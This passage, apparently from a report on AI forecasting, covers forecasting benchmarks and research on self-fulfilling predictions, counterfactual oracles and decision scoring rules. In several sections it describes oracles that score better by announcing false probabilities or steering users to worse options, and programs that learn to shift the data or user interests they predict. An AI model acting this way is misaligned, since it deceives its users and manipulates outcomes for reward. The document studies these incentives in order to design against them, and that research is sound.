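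This comparison is noisy because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions from those the current systems answered, and only a statistical adjustment connects the two. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) identifies a separate problem, that ForecastBench gives its entrants the current market price. Of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August 2026, 442 did worse than the price they were given. None clearly did better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests, since about 26 of 527 useless forecasters would pass an ordinary 5% test by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest to beating the price, but their good scores on market questions may still be largely due to having it.

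Metaculus compares bots with professional forecasters more directly. A team of the ten best bots and a group of professionals, chosen for their records on the site, answer the same questions during the same season, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the results for the 99 questions they shared in spring 2026. To score a yes/no question, Metaculus divides the bots' probability for the actual outcome by the professionals' probability, takes the natural logarithm of that ratio, and multiplies it by 100. A score of −20 means that the bots' probability for the outcome was about 18% lower than the professionals'.

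| Season | Bots' average score against professionals | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The professionals have won every season, but their lead over the bots has almost disappeared. Individual professionals did better than the team result suggests, taking the top four places in summer 2026 and six of the top ten. Combining more bots did not help. A team of all 274 scored −12.08 because the many weak forecasters made the combined forecast worse.

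An AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to humans and bots, for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times, the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and beat four start-ups that had together raised more than $15 million. This suggests that general improvements in language models matter more than elaborate engineering, although one contest isn't enough to separate skill from luck, and the human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the start-up Preseen, compares such wins to exhibition results.

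The live tests suggest that the best systems are about as accurate as the best humans on questions that resolve within a few months, but they don't establish that AI is ahead. The Metaculus Cup covers only about four months, and good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test them rigorously over several years. AI forecasts are already much cheaper and faster. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A user can therefore ask hundreds of small questions that wouldn't justify hiring a team.

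### Predicting the results of experiments

An unpublished experiment makes a good forecasting question because its result is definite and the model can't have read it. The best evidence on such forecasts comes from the study of survey experiments described earlier. GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects, even for results that were not yet public, but exaggerated their size. Such predictions are therefore better for ranking experiments than for estimating effect sizes.

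Ranking could still save a laboratory a lot of work. Suppose that 10% of its proposed experiments would succeed, and that a model selects 70% of these but also 20% of the failures. Out of 1,000 proposals, it would select 70 successes and 180 failures, so 28% of the selected experiments would work, almost three times the rate from choosing at random. But the laboratory would miss the 30 successes that the model rejected. To check the rejections, it could also run a few rejected proposals chosen at random, much as the funder described earlier could back a random project alongside the oracle's choice.

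Companies hope to sell forecasts for such decisions. A co-founder of FutureSearch suggests in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that customers could use the forecasts to choose which medical treatments to fund. The survey study does not show that this would work, because predicting how people respond to a message is very different from predicting how a drug acts in the body.

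### Checking forecasts that nobody can settle yet

Many important questions won't resolve for decades. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking FutureSearch's system how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system answered 7%, partly because the country doesn't routinely measure how many people catch colds, so even a real fall might be hard to demonstrate. The question therefore has a distant deadline and also lacks routine data to settle it. The 7% could mean that a halving is unlikely, or that nobody would be able to confirm one.

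A user can check whether a system's answers agree with each other even when there is no outcome to score them against. The simplest check is to ask separately for the probability of an event and the probability of its negation, which must sum to one. Other checks compare answers to related questions. A fall in colds of at least 25% must be at least as likely as a fall of at least 50% by the same date, and a halving by 2045 must be at least as likely as one by 2040. Two events together can't be more likely than either one alone.

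A failed consistency check shows that at least one answer is wrong, even before the outcome is known. Suppose a system gives an event a probability of 70% and its negation 50%. The two should add up to 100%, so subtracting 10 points from each makes them consistent, at 60% and 40%. The table shows the sum of the Brier scores for both answers.

| Outcome | 70% and 50% | 60% and 40% |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 |
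| The event does not happen | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

The corrected answers score better either way. This check is fair only if the negation covers everything that the original question excludes. If the original question becomes void when data are missing, its negation must become void too, or the two probabilities may not sum to one.

Passing is much weaker evidence. A system that answers 50% to every question and its negation always passes this check. A system also passes whether it gives the halving of colds 7% and its negation 93%, or 70% and 30%. It can also pass by recognising the second question as the reverse of the first and subtracting its earlier answer from 100%. If developers train a model to pass the checks, its errors may become consistent without getting any smaller.

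## Predictions that change what they predict

A forecast that a concert will sell out can make people hurry to buy tickets. If the concert then sells out, the forecast was right, but partly because people heard it. The live tests described above mostly avoid this problem because few people act on a test forecast. If millions of people trusted an oracle, its forecasts would often affect the outcomes they predicted.

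Researchers call a prediction performative if it changes the probability of what it predicts. Let *q* be the probability that an oracle announces, and let *f*(*q*) be the event's actual probability once people have heard it. For tomorrow's weather, *f*(*q*) is the same whatever the oracle announces. For the concert, *f*(*q*) may rise with *q*. An announcement is a fixed point if *f*(*q*) = *q*, so it is still correct after people have heard it.

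If f has no sudden jumps, it has at least one fixed point. f(0) can't be below 0 and f(1) can't be above 1, so the graph of f must meet the line y = q somewhere. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) traces this result to work from 1954 by Grunberg and Modigliani and by Simon, who were replying to claims that correct public predictions of social events were impossible.

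If f does jump, there may be no correct announcement. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many cases is above 50%, and distancing always works. Any forecast above 50% then leads to few cases and any other forecast leads to many, so whatever the forecaster announces is wrong.

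A public forecast can thus have one correct value, several or none. It meets the second condition for a well-specified target only if a rule fixed in advance determines which announcement the oracle should make. The obvious rule, choosing the announcement with the best expected accuracy score, has two faults.

### What an accuracy score rewards

Suppose that the concert has two fixed points, 0.8 and 0.3. Both announcements would be honest. With the logarithmic score, their expected scores are

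0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.500,
0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.7 ln 0.7 = −0.611.

A system that maximises its expected score would choose 0.8 over 0.3, because the outcome is then easier to predict. The score does not depend on whether a sell-out would be good. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, with fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Honest announcements of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected logarithmic score, −0.325, although the bank would probably survive after an announcement of 0.1 and probably fail after one of 0.9.

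The second fault appears even when there is only one fixed point. Suppose that the concert's actual chance of selling out is

f(q) = 0.4 + 0.4q.

The only fixed point is 2/3, where the expected score is −0.637. If the oracle announces 0.8 instead, the actual probability is 0.72, and the expected score is

0.72 ln 0.8 + 0.28 ln 0.2 = −0.611.

The oracle scores better by announcing a false probability. Its score is highest when it announces about 0.82, which overstates the actual probability by 9 percentage points.

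To see why, consider how the expected score changes as the announcement rises. Its slope is

[f(q)/q − (1 − f(q))/(1 − q)] + f′(q) ln [q/(1 − q)],

where f′(q) is the change in the actual probability per unit change in the announcement. The part in square brackets rewards accuracy, and it is zero when q = f(q). The last part rewards influence. At the fixed point of 2/3 it equals 0.4 × ln 2, or about 0.28, so a slightly higher announcement improves the score. The small loss in accuracy costs less than the oracle gains from a more predictable concert. At a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, the reward for influence disappears only if a small change in the announcement has no effect or the announcement is exactly 50%.

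The Brier score produces an even worse answer here. Announcing 100% minimizes the expected penalty, although the actual probability is then only 80%. The expected penalty is 0.2, compared with 0.222 for the honest answer.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule removes this problem in general. For any such rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a reaction whose only fixed point is that probability, but for which a different announcement scores better. These reactions dampen the forecast's influence, so the problem can arise even when the world doesn't amplify every prediction. They also show that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring announcement for a randomly drawn smooth reaction has probability zero of being a fixed point between 0 and 1.

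The size of the error depends on how strongly people react. For a yes/no question and the Brier score, the paper's bound means that the announcement can differ from the actual probability by at most half the steepest slope of f. If each ten-point change in the forecast moves the actual probability by at most 0.2 percentage points, the error is at most one point, which hardly matters. With a slope of 0.4, it can be 20 points, as in the concert example. Several fixed points require a stronger reaction. If 0.3 and 0.8 are both fixed points, for instance, the actual probability has to rise by as much as the announcement does between them. Most of these problems therefore matter for a widely trusted oracle but not for an obscure forecaster.

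In simulations with five possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues generated random reactions to predictions and found the best announcement for 948 of them. The average distance between the announced and actual probabilities was 0.10, about the distance produced by moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. This shows that large errors can occur without a specially chosen example, but because the reactions were arbitrary, it doesn't estimate how far off a real oracle's answers would be.

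For yes/no questions where people's reaction has a known maximum slope, Oesterheld and colleagues can design a proper scoring rule that makes the error as small as desired. The rule is impractical because the penalty for a small misreport varies enormously with the probability. They compare it to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. They prove that every rule with this guarantee has the same defect, and that no rule can give the guarantee with three or more outcomes. If there are several fixed points, their yes/no rule still favours the highest or the lowest. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had earlier found a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation, in a more specific model that includes audits.

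Boeken and colleagues propose scoring an estimate of the gap between the announced probability q and the probability f(q) that the announcement produces. Suppose a company could make the same announcement in two separate but identical towns, and let y and z be 1 if the concert sells out there and 0 if it doesn't. On average, the product (q − y)(q − z) equals (q − f(q))², which is zero at every fixed point and positive everywhere else. Unlike the logarithmic score, this penalty doesn't reward making the concert predictable. But a single yes/no outcome isn't enough for an unbiased estimate of the squared gap, and many important events happen only once.

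### Fitting the forecast to what has already happened

Another remedy is to change how the system arrives at its announcement. Oesterheld and colleagues consider procedures that treat the outcome probabilities as fixed while improving the forecast. Developers observe the outcomes after one announcement, fit the next announcement to those outcomes as if the announcement did not affect them, and repeat.

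For the concert, an initial announcement of 0 gives an actual probability of 0.4. Announcing 0.4 next gives 0.56, announcing 0.56 gives 0.624, and so on towards the honest answer of 2/3. The procedure never compares the worlds that different announcements would create.

The question about the bank has several honest answers, and which one the forecast reaches depends on where it starts. With the reaction that Oesterheld and colleagues specify, a first announcement of 0.5 leads to 0.476, then 0.446, and eventually 0.1, while a first announcement of 0.7 leads up to 0.9. Reaching a fixed point by accident of the starting value is safer than having a system choose one to serve a goal, but the bank's customers could still be harmed if the forecast settles at 0.9.

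The remedy also depends on the learning algorithm ignoring its influence on what it predicts. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* with small programs that could improve their scores either by predicting better or by changing the data they would later predict.

In the simplest test, a program predicts two random numbers each round. Both average zero, and the penalty is the squared error, so the best prediction for each is zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one number makes the other easier to predict in the next round. If the second number normally has a variance of 1 and this removes all of it, predicting just over 0.5 raises the program's expected penalty by about 0.25 now and lowers it by 1 in the next round.

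Programs trained by ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts parameters to reduce current errors, did not learn the trick. A prediction above 0.5 raises the current error, and gradient descent does not account for the later errors it reduces. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains several programs in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. This often produced programs that used the trick. Population-based training compares programs after their earlier predictions have affected the data, so it favours those whose predictions made the task easier, even though the error measure is the same.

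Another test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays each round against its own past self. Cooperating lowers its reward in the current round but raises it in the next. Krueger and colleagues set the program to count only its current reward, so it should never have cooperated. Some learning methods still produced cooperation, including in some cases Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action. A system can therefore learn to give up current reward for later reward even when its designer set it to count only current reward.

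The researchers also simulated a content recommendation service that predicts what its users will click. Population-based training caused users' interests to drift earlier, faster and further than ordinary training did. It also changed the user base more for the same performance.

Krueger and colleagues moved each learner between copies of its environment so that it would not benefit from changes it had made. This worked in the two simple tests but not in the recommendation simulation.

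The researchers designed these toy environments to make influence possible and, in the simple tests, easy to discover. The results show that the error measure alone doesn't determine whether a system learns to use its influence, but they don't show that today's language models manipulate their users to improve their predictions. A company that trains several models on fixed text, releases them all and keeps whichever predicts best after release has added a selection step of the same kind.

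### Text that already exists, and text that models write

A prediction can't change text that already exists or an outcome that has already happened. In these cases f(q) is constant, so ordinary language-model training and backtesting don't directly reward a model for influencing what it predicts. Training on people's ratings of a model's answers is different, because the reward depends on how readers react to those answers.

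But existing text doesn't determine how the model will behave once people read its predictions. Rubi and Johannes point out that historical data contain no cases in which the oracle's own prediction affected the outcome. An oracle that fits the data perfectly could therefore predict the world as it will be after people read its answer, or as it would have been without an answer. It might also predict a world in which people consult some oracle, without identifying that oracle as itself.

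Predictions can still change what they predict indirectly, because models write some of the text that later models learn from. Treutlein gives a deliberately artificial example. A model predicts a number, *n*, and its developers then train it to predict *n* + 1. If it predicts 7, they train it on 8, and once it predicts 8, they train it on 9, so the right answer changes each time the model learns it. If the numbers start again at 0 after 9, the model's predictions keep cycling through the same ten numbers. If the developers instead train it on exactly what it predicted, it may become very confident in one answer, even if nothing outside the training loop supports it.

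Real training data are less extreme, because people keep contributing text. Suppose half the new text on a topic comes from people, who make a certain claim 30% of the time, and half comes from a model that makes the claim as often as its last training data did. If the model starts at 50%, the rate in the next dataset is 40%, then 35%, gradually approaching the human rate of 30%. Without the human half, the rate would stay at 50%. Selection can undo this correction, as in the earlier example of reviewers who prefer persuasive drafts.

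None of these loops requires a model to plan. A more capable model might also notice that its training text came from close copies of itself, and choose a prediction that would be convenient if all the copies made it. This reasoning is discussed later with the safety properties. Treutlein's numbered groups, described above, prevent both problems if developers can keep the groups separate.

### The counterfactual oracle

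Some questions need live answers, and developers may want to train on the results. The counterfactual oracle of Armstrong and O'Rourke is designed for this case. It works as follows:

1. Someone asks a question whose answer an automatic system will be able to grade later.
2. The oracle commits to an answer before anyone can see it.
3. A random device decides whether to hide the answer, with a small probability such as 1%.
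4. If the device hides it, nobody reads the answer until the outcome is known. The system then grades it, and the oracle learns from the result.
5. If the device doesn't hide it, people read and use the answer, but the oracle receives no score for it.

Let *c* be the event's probability when nobody reads the answer. The oracle's expected score is then

0.01 × [c ln q + (1 − c) ln (1 − q)],

plus a constant for the cases in which people do read it. Since *c* doesn't depend on *q*, the best answer is simply q = c. The oracle gains nothing by persuading its readers of anything, because whenever it has readers it has no score. There is also only one right answer, even if the same question would otherwise have several fixed points.

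Counterfactual oracles are especially good for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when people ask an oracle about future risks, they want a prediction that leads them to prevent what it predicts. In the Covid-19 example, no public forecast could be correct, but a counterfactual oracle can correctly report that there would be many cases if nobody read its answer. Policymakers then read the answer and impose distancing.

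The main drawback is slow learning. If the device hides 1% of answers, 1,000 questions produce only about 10 graded answers, and getting 10,000 would take about a million questions. Hiding 10% would speed up learning tenfold, but one in ten users would get no answer, including some with urgent questions. Training on past questions is much faster, but Rubi and Johannes note that it isn't equivalent, because the hidden cases come from a world in which people usually read the oracle's answers and historical data don't come from such a world.

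People can also defeat the design by asking again. If the device hides the answer to a government's question about an epidemic, an official will probably rephrase the question. The device shows the second answer with a probability of 99%, and the government acts on it. The system later grades the first answer against an outcome that the second has influenced, so the oracle is again learning to make predictions that come true when people read them. To prevent this, the device would have to hide every answer on the topic until the outcome was known, and somebody would have to decide which questions count as the same topic. Even answers to different questions may reveal the hidden one.

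A second oracle causes similar trouble. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts a world in which its own answer is hidden, but people in that world still read the other oracle's answer.

In the concert example, suppose people react to either company's forecast according to f(q) = 0.4 + 0.4q. If the first oracle announces 50%, the second should predict 60%. The first should then change its prediction to 64%, and the second to 65.6%. Their predictions converge to 2/3, the fixed point that hiding the answers was meant to make irrelevant. If there were several fixed points, the oracles could end up at any that this process can reach, and neither oracle's scoring rule would determine which. Hiding one oracle's answers makes less difference as the number of oracles grows.

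### Changing the imagined world

Since hiding one answer isn't always enough, researchers have considered other imaginary worlds for the oracle to predict. One has no such oracle. But people in that world would still have the question, so they might build an oracle to answer it, and the prediction would depend on that oracle's answer. Rubi and Johannes conclude that the imagined world must be one where oracles are impossible.

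This removes the loop but makes many answers less useful. A world without AI might still produce good alignment research, but it wouldn't produce good policies for delaying the deployment of advanced AI. The definition of an oracle is also unclear, since trading programs make predictions that move markets, and people can inflate an asset bubble without any machine. No outcomes from a world without oracles exist to train on, so the target fails the condition on training.

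In another variant, the oracle predicts what would happen if people instead read the answer of a much simpler oracle that always gives the same probabilities. This keeps the imagined world closer to the real one, and no loop arises because the simple oracle's answer is fixed. The table compares the variants for the concert, assuming a 50% chance of selling out if nobody reads a forecast.

| What people read in the imagined world | Oracle's answer | Actual chance after people read it |
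|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 60% |
| A simple oracle that always says 50% | 60% | 64% |
| An oracle that predicts the effect of the simple one | 64% | 65.6% |
| This oracle's own answer | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Each extra layer reduces the error here because people's reaction has a slope of only 0.4. A steeper reaction could make the error grow. The choice of simple oracle also matters, and Rubi and Johannes warn that letting the real oracle control that choice would be dangerous.

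*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes hiding answers only in the world model that the system uses to plan, so real users would always get their answers. The developers would then have to rely on that model being right about what happens when an answer is hidden, because they would no longer have real cases to check it against.

### Answering with an interval

Heitzig objects to all questions of the form "what would happen if nobody read this?". Someone who asks such a question intends to read the answer, so the answer describes a world she already knows is not hers. He also thinks it is a mistake to try to remove an oracle's influence, because people consult oracles in order to act on what they learn. He worries instead that a capable system could steer events by choosing among several self-fulfilling answers.

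His example is a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how much money they provide and how hard everyone works. The fixed points are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. The one at 0.8 is unstable, because if the announced probability is slightly above or below 0.8, the actual probability is even further from 0.8 in the same direction. If nobody gives her a forecast, her chance of success is 0.4.

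Heitzig's solution is for the oracle to report a set of probabilities chosen by a fixed rule. In the simplest version, the set is an interval. The founder must be able to narrow the interval in any way she likes, act on the narrower version, and still end up with an actual probability inside the original. The oracle reports the smallest interval that meets this requirement and includes the probability the outcome would have if the oracle gave no forecast.

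To work out the answer, suppose that people react to an interval as they would to its midpoint. The calculation starts at 0.4, the chance of success without a forecast. With the reaction curve that Heitzig uses for single numbers, announcing 0.4 lowers the actual probability to about 0.31, so the interval has to stretch from 0.31 to 0.4. Announcing 0.31 would lower it to 0.23, and announcing 0.23 would lower it to 0.17. The lower end keeps falling until it reaches the fixed point at 0.1, where it stops. The answer is

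[0.1, 0.4].

Any interval within this one has a midpoint between 0.1 and 0.4, and announcing it leads to an actual probability between 0.1 and about 0.31. The founder therefore can't make the answer false by narrowing the interval. Heitzig proves that the same shortcut works whenever a higher announcement never lowers the actual probability, the reaction has no jumps, and any result of announcing a range could also come from announcing a single value in it. The interval then runs from the probability without a forecast to the fixed point that repeated announcements would reach if they started from that probability.

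The oracle has nothing left to choose, but its answer still affects the founder. If she reads the interval [0.1, 0.4] and everyone reacts to its midpoint, 0.25, her chance of success falls to about 0.18, compared with 0.4 if she had never asked. Asking the question reduces her chance by more than half, even though the interval is accurate and the rule contains no hidden preferences.

The answer also leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, so she doesn't learn that a confident announcement could have made itself true. Heitzig offers a second rule that includes every fixed point, which here gives [0.1, 0.9]. This treats the possibilities more equally, but she learns very little from it. He regards the choice between the two rules as a modelling decision and leaves open which is better.

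The assumption about midpoints also matters. In Heitzig's worked example, a wide range unsettles the founder and pulls the outcome back towards 0.4. Without the restriction to intervals, his first rule then produces a set that contains everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered values above that.

In every version, the oracle must estimate how people would react to answers it never gives, but only the result of the answer it does give can be observed. Heitzig lists this as an open problem. A fixed rule can prevent the oracle from choosing an answer strategically, but it can't correct a mistaken estimate of people's reactions.

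### Leaving the choice to audited code

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes Scientist AI, which separates prediction from publication. A Predictor estimates probabilities, and a Scaffold of ordinary code around it controls which answers are released.

The Predictor treats the published answer as an intervention, so that answer gives no evidence about earlier events. Developers can ask for the probability that the concert will sell out if the system publishes 80%, and the right answer is 72%. If they ask about publishing 50% instead, the right answer is 60%. Each question has a single answer, so the Predictor never has to find a fixed point or choose among several.

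The Scaffold looks for a number *q* that the Predictor would still give after taking its publication into account:

q = P(event | do(publish q)).

For the concert, it would find 2/3. If several numbers pass the test, it selects one using explicit criteria that people have written in advance and can audit. If none passes, it can publish the number that comes closest or withhold an answer. Heitzig's suggested criteria include measures of calibration, the remaining gap between the two sides of the equation, and a preference for the answer with the lowest predicted probability of harm.

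Bengio and colleagues also forbid the kind of feedback that Krueger and colleagues studied. The Predictor trains on a fixed dataset, no learning signal passes back through a published answer, and developers may not choose between versions by how well they predicted after release. Results observed later can go into a larger dataset for a new training run, but only as ordinary observations. Earlier models can therefore still slowly shape the data that later ones train on, although no training run rewards a model for exploiting this.

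The Predictor still has to learn how people react to published forecasts. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small, artificial situations in which a prediction affects its own outcome, and adding the results to the training data. Experiments would be needed to show whether lessons from these situations carry over to a stock market, and the paper sets out requirements for a system without testing one.

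The separation also exposes a value judgement, but doesn't remove it. Rubi and Johannes observe that an oracle that picks the fixed point that is better for humanity has much the same alignment problem as an AI that acts directly, which people hoped to avoid by building an oracle. Bengio and colleagues let people inspect the choice. In the bank example, a rule that prefers less harm would select a forecast of 10% instead of 90%, and few people would object. Choosing a forecast of share prices is harder because each answer benefits different investors. Heitzig offers his construction as a criterion that favours nobody, but he acknowledges that his oracle reports a set of answers, while the Scaffold releases only one.

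The Covid-19 example shows why consistency is a poor guide by itself. No forecast is consistent, so the Scaffold might look for the one with the smallest gap between forecast and outcome. If it publishes 50%, policymakers do nothing, many people fall ill, and the forecast is off by 50 points. If it publishes 51%, policymakers impose distancing, few people fall ill, and the forecast is off by 51 points. If the Scaffold only minimised the gap, it would publish 50% and the epidemic would go ahead.

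Boeken and colleagues suggest publishing two forecasts instead, one of many cases without distancing and one of few cases with it. Both are correct whatever policymakers do after reading them, because in this example a forecast affects the number of cases only through the decision about distancing. But Boeken and colleagues also prove that ordinary proper scoring rules don't guarantee honest answers to such questions, because the published forecasts can influence which option policymakers choose, and therefore which forecast can be checked.

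## Predicting the results of each option before choosing

Bostrom hoped to ask an oracle what would happen under each option people might choose. The two Covid-19 forecasts, one with distancing and one without, are answers to this kind of question. The goal is to estimate the probability of every outcome under each option.

Such forecasts need a detailed list of options to stay correct after people have read them. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives the example of a professor who chooses between restaurants without deciding what to order. A forecast that he won't enjoy one of them may fulfill itself by leading him to order something cheap there, which he then doesn't enjoy. Listing meals as well as restaurants would prevent this.

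Checking the answers is harder. A company that launches product A never finds out how product B would have sold, so it can only score the forecast for A. The forecasts also influence which product it launches, and therefore which forecast it scores.

### How a forecaster can steer the choice

Suppose that option A succeeds with probability 0.5 and option B with probability 0.05. The user takes whichever has the higher forecast, and the forecaster receives the logarithmic score for that option. Honest forecasts lead the user to A, with an expected score of

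0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.693.

If the forecaster instead reports 0.01 for A and 0.05 for B, the user takes B, and the expected score is

0.05 ln 0.05 + 0.95 ln 0.95 = −0.199.

The forecaster does better by steering the user to option B, even though B is ten times less likely to succeed than option A. Its track record would look excellent, because its forecast for B is accurate and nobody tests its false forecast for A.

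The lie raises the forecaster's score because near-certain failure is easy to predict. Another symmetric scoring rule would not help. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so its designer doesn't have to write down which ones the user prefers. Hudson reports that Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no such rule can give a single forecaster the right incentives if the user always takes the option that looks best. Researchers have found ways around this result by having the user sometimes take another option, by making the score depend on how good the outcome is, or by adding a second forecaster.

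Markets have a related problem, since traders can sometimes profit by making a forecast less accurate. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which people bet on the results of each option and all bets on the rejected options are cancelled. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager who uses such a market to choose between two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B 80%. A trader believes that the right figures are 70% and 80%. The market pays traders for improving its forecasts, so this trader can earn nothing if the manager hires B, whose forecast is already right. The trader therefore corrects A's forecast to 70% and pushes B's below that. The manager hires A, the bets on B are cancelled, and the trader is paid for correcting A's forecast.

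### Taking every option with some probability

Chen and colleagues remove the incentive by having the user choose at random, with probabilities that may depend on the forecasts, and dividing the score by the probability of the option taken. Let *d*(A) and *d*(B) be these probabilities, and let *s*(A) and *s*(B) be the expected scores of the two forecasts if somebody tests them. The forecaster's expected score is

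d(A) × s(A)/d(A) + d(B) × s(B)/d(B) = s(A) + s(B).

The probabilities of choosing each option cancel out of the expected score, so the forecaster gains nothing by changing them. Suppose the user takes the better-looking option 99% of the time and the other 1%. Honest forecasts now have an expected score of −0.693 − 0.199 = −0.892. Reporting 0.01 for A still steers the user to B, but it lowers the expected score to −2.506, because the score is multiplied by 100 in the rare cases where the user picks A.

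Chen and colleagues also prove that a scoring rule can reward honest predictions about every option only if every option has some chance of being chosen. If the user never chooses B, two forecasters who disagree only about B always get the same score for the same report, so no rule can reward both for honesty.

In the example, random choice only lowers the user's overall success rate from 50% to 49.55%. But a 1% chance of taking the worse option would be unacceptable if that option could kill a patient. Making the chance smaller increases the multiplier, and the largest possible payment to the forecaster grows without limit. Suppose a forecaster could earn at most $1,000 on any option before the division, and the user has a budget of $50,000. Each option then needs a probability of at least 2%, so the user can consider at most 50 options.

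An AI forecaster needs data rather than money, and rare tests supply little of it, just as they do for the counterfactual oracle. The large multipliers on the scores from those tests also make the training signal noisy. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) applies this kind of score to learning programs that make many decisions in a row, the setting where such data are easiest to get.

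The user also has to obey the random draw. A manager who draws the slower developer will still want to hire the faster one, and Chen and colleagues concede that a promise to follow the draw isn't credible. If forecasters expect the manager to break that promise, they again have an incentive to steer the manager's choice.

### Rewarding good results

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask which scoring rules make it best for a forecaster to recommend the best option and honestly describe its likely results, when the user always follows the recommendation. They prove that, apart from some edge cases, any such rule must give the same expected score to two forecasts for the recommended option if they imply the same expected utility. The rule can therefore strictly reward the right recommendation and the right expected utility, but no other detail of the option's results.

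One rule that does this gives the forecaster a score of *my* − *m*²/2, where *m* is the expected utility it reports and *y* is the utility the user obtains. Here, success counts as 1 and failure as 0. If the forecaster recommends A, its expected score is 0.5*m* − *m*²/2, which reaches a maximum of 0.125 at *m* = 0.5. If it recommends B, its highest expected score is 0.00125, at *m* = 0.05. It therefore recommends A and reports A's true chance of success.

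Oesterheld and Conitzer interpret such rules as selling the forecaster shares in the user's project. Each share pays *y*, and the price rises as the forecaster buys more. The forecaster buys until the price equals what it expects a share to pay, so the user can infer its estimate from the number of shares it buys. Owning shares also gives the forecaster a reason to recommend the option with the best results.

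When the only possible outcomes are success and failure, the expected utility determines the probability, so the user learns the full forecast for the recommended option. With more possible outcomes, the expected utility can leave out important information. A treatment that gives every patient five more years of life has the same expected benefit as one that gives half of them ten years and the other half none. If the user values only the average number of years, no rule of this kind can reward the forecaster for revealing which of these treatments it has recommended. The user also gets no rewarded forecasts for the other options, and so can't tell how close the second-best one was.

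A second forecaster can supply the missing details if it has no influence over the choice. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, an expert who knows the best option recommends it and is paid in proportion to the result. A second expert then predicts that option's outcomes and receives an ordinary Brier score.

The drawback for AI safety is that the forecaster's reward now depends on how well the outcome matches the user's values. Somebody has to write those values into the score, which is the difficulty that a pure predictor was supposed to avoid. Hudson adds that the method can fail if an outcome changes the user's values or ability to report them honestly. A powerful system rewarded for reported satisfaction might recommend such an outcome.

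A forecaster may also have a stake in the decision from the start. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) designs scoring rules for experts who benefit directly from some decisions and would otherwise misreport to bring them about. A designer needs to know roughly how large the stake is to outweigh it, and this would be difficult to learn for an AI whose goals are unknown.

### Setting two forecasters against each other

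Hudson keeps the symmetric score and the user who always takes the option that looks best, but adds a second forecaster. Each forecaster's final score is its ordinary score for the option taken minus the other forecaster's. The final scores always sum to zero, and making the outcome easier to predict raises both ordinary scores equally, so neither forecaster gains by it.

Suppose the user judges each option by the most favourable forecast it received. If one forecaster reports 0.01 for A and the other honestly reports 0.5, the user still takes A, and the liar can expect to lose by 1.61. If both report 0.01, the user takes B and both score zero, but either could expect to gain 1.61 by switching to the truth about A. Exaggerating B's chances also fails, because if both report 60% for B, the user takes B, and either forecaster could expect to win by about 0.70 by correcting its own report to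 5%, which wouldn't change the user's choice.

In an equilibrium, neither forecaster can do better by changing only its own report. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the user takes the truly best option and both forecasts for it are honest. Forecasts for the other options can still be wrong. With two forecasters, the user can average their forecasts instead, if the user's preferences meet a standard consistency condition. Hudson also proves that if the rule is symmetric, only a zero-sum score can achieve this, so developers are unlikely to get the right incentives by accident.

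The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. Without that assumption, a forecaster can gain by lying. Suppose the better-informed forecaster believes that developer A has a 70% chance and developer B an 80% chance, while its rival believes 60% and 80%. If both are honest and the manager averages their forecasts, the manager hires B and both score zero. If the better-informed forecaster instead reports 40% for B, B's average falls to 60%, below A's 65%. The manager then hires A, and the liar can expect to win by 0.022. Using the most favourable forecast for each developer would block this lie, because the manager would still use the rival's 80% for B. But if the rival had put A at 30%, the better-informed forecaster could claim 81% for A, get A hired and still expect to gain about 0.30. Hudson leaves the case of forecasters with different information to future work.

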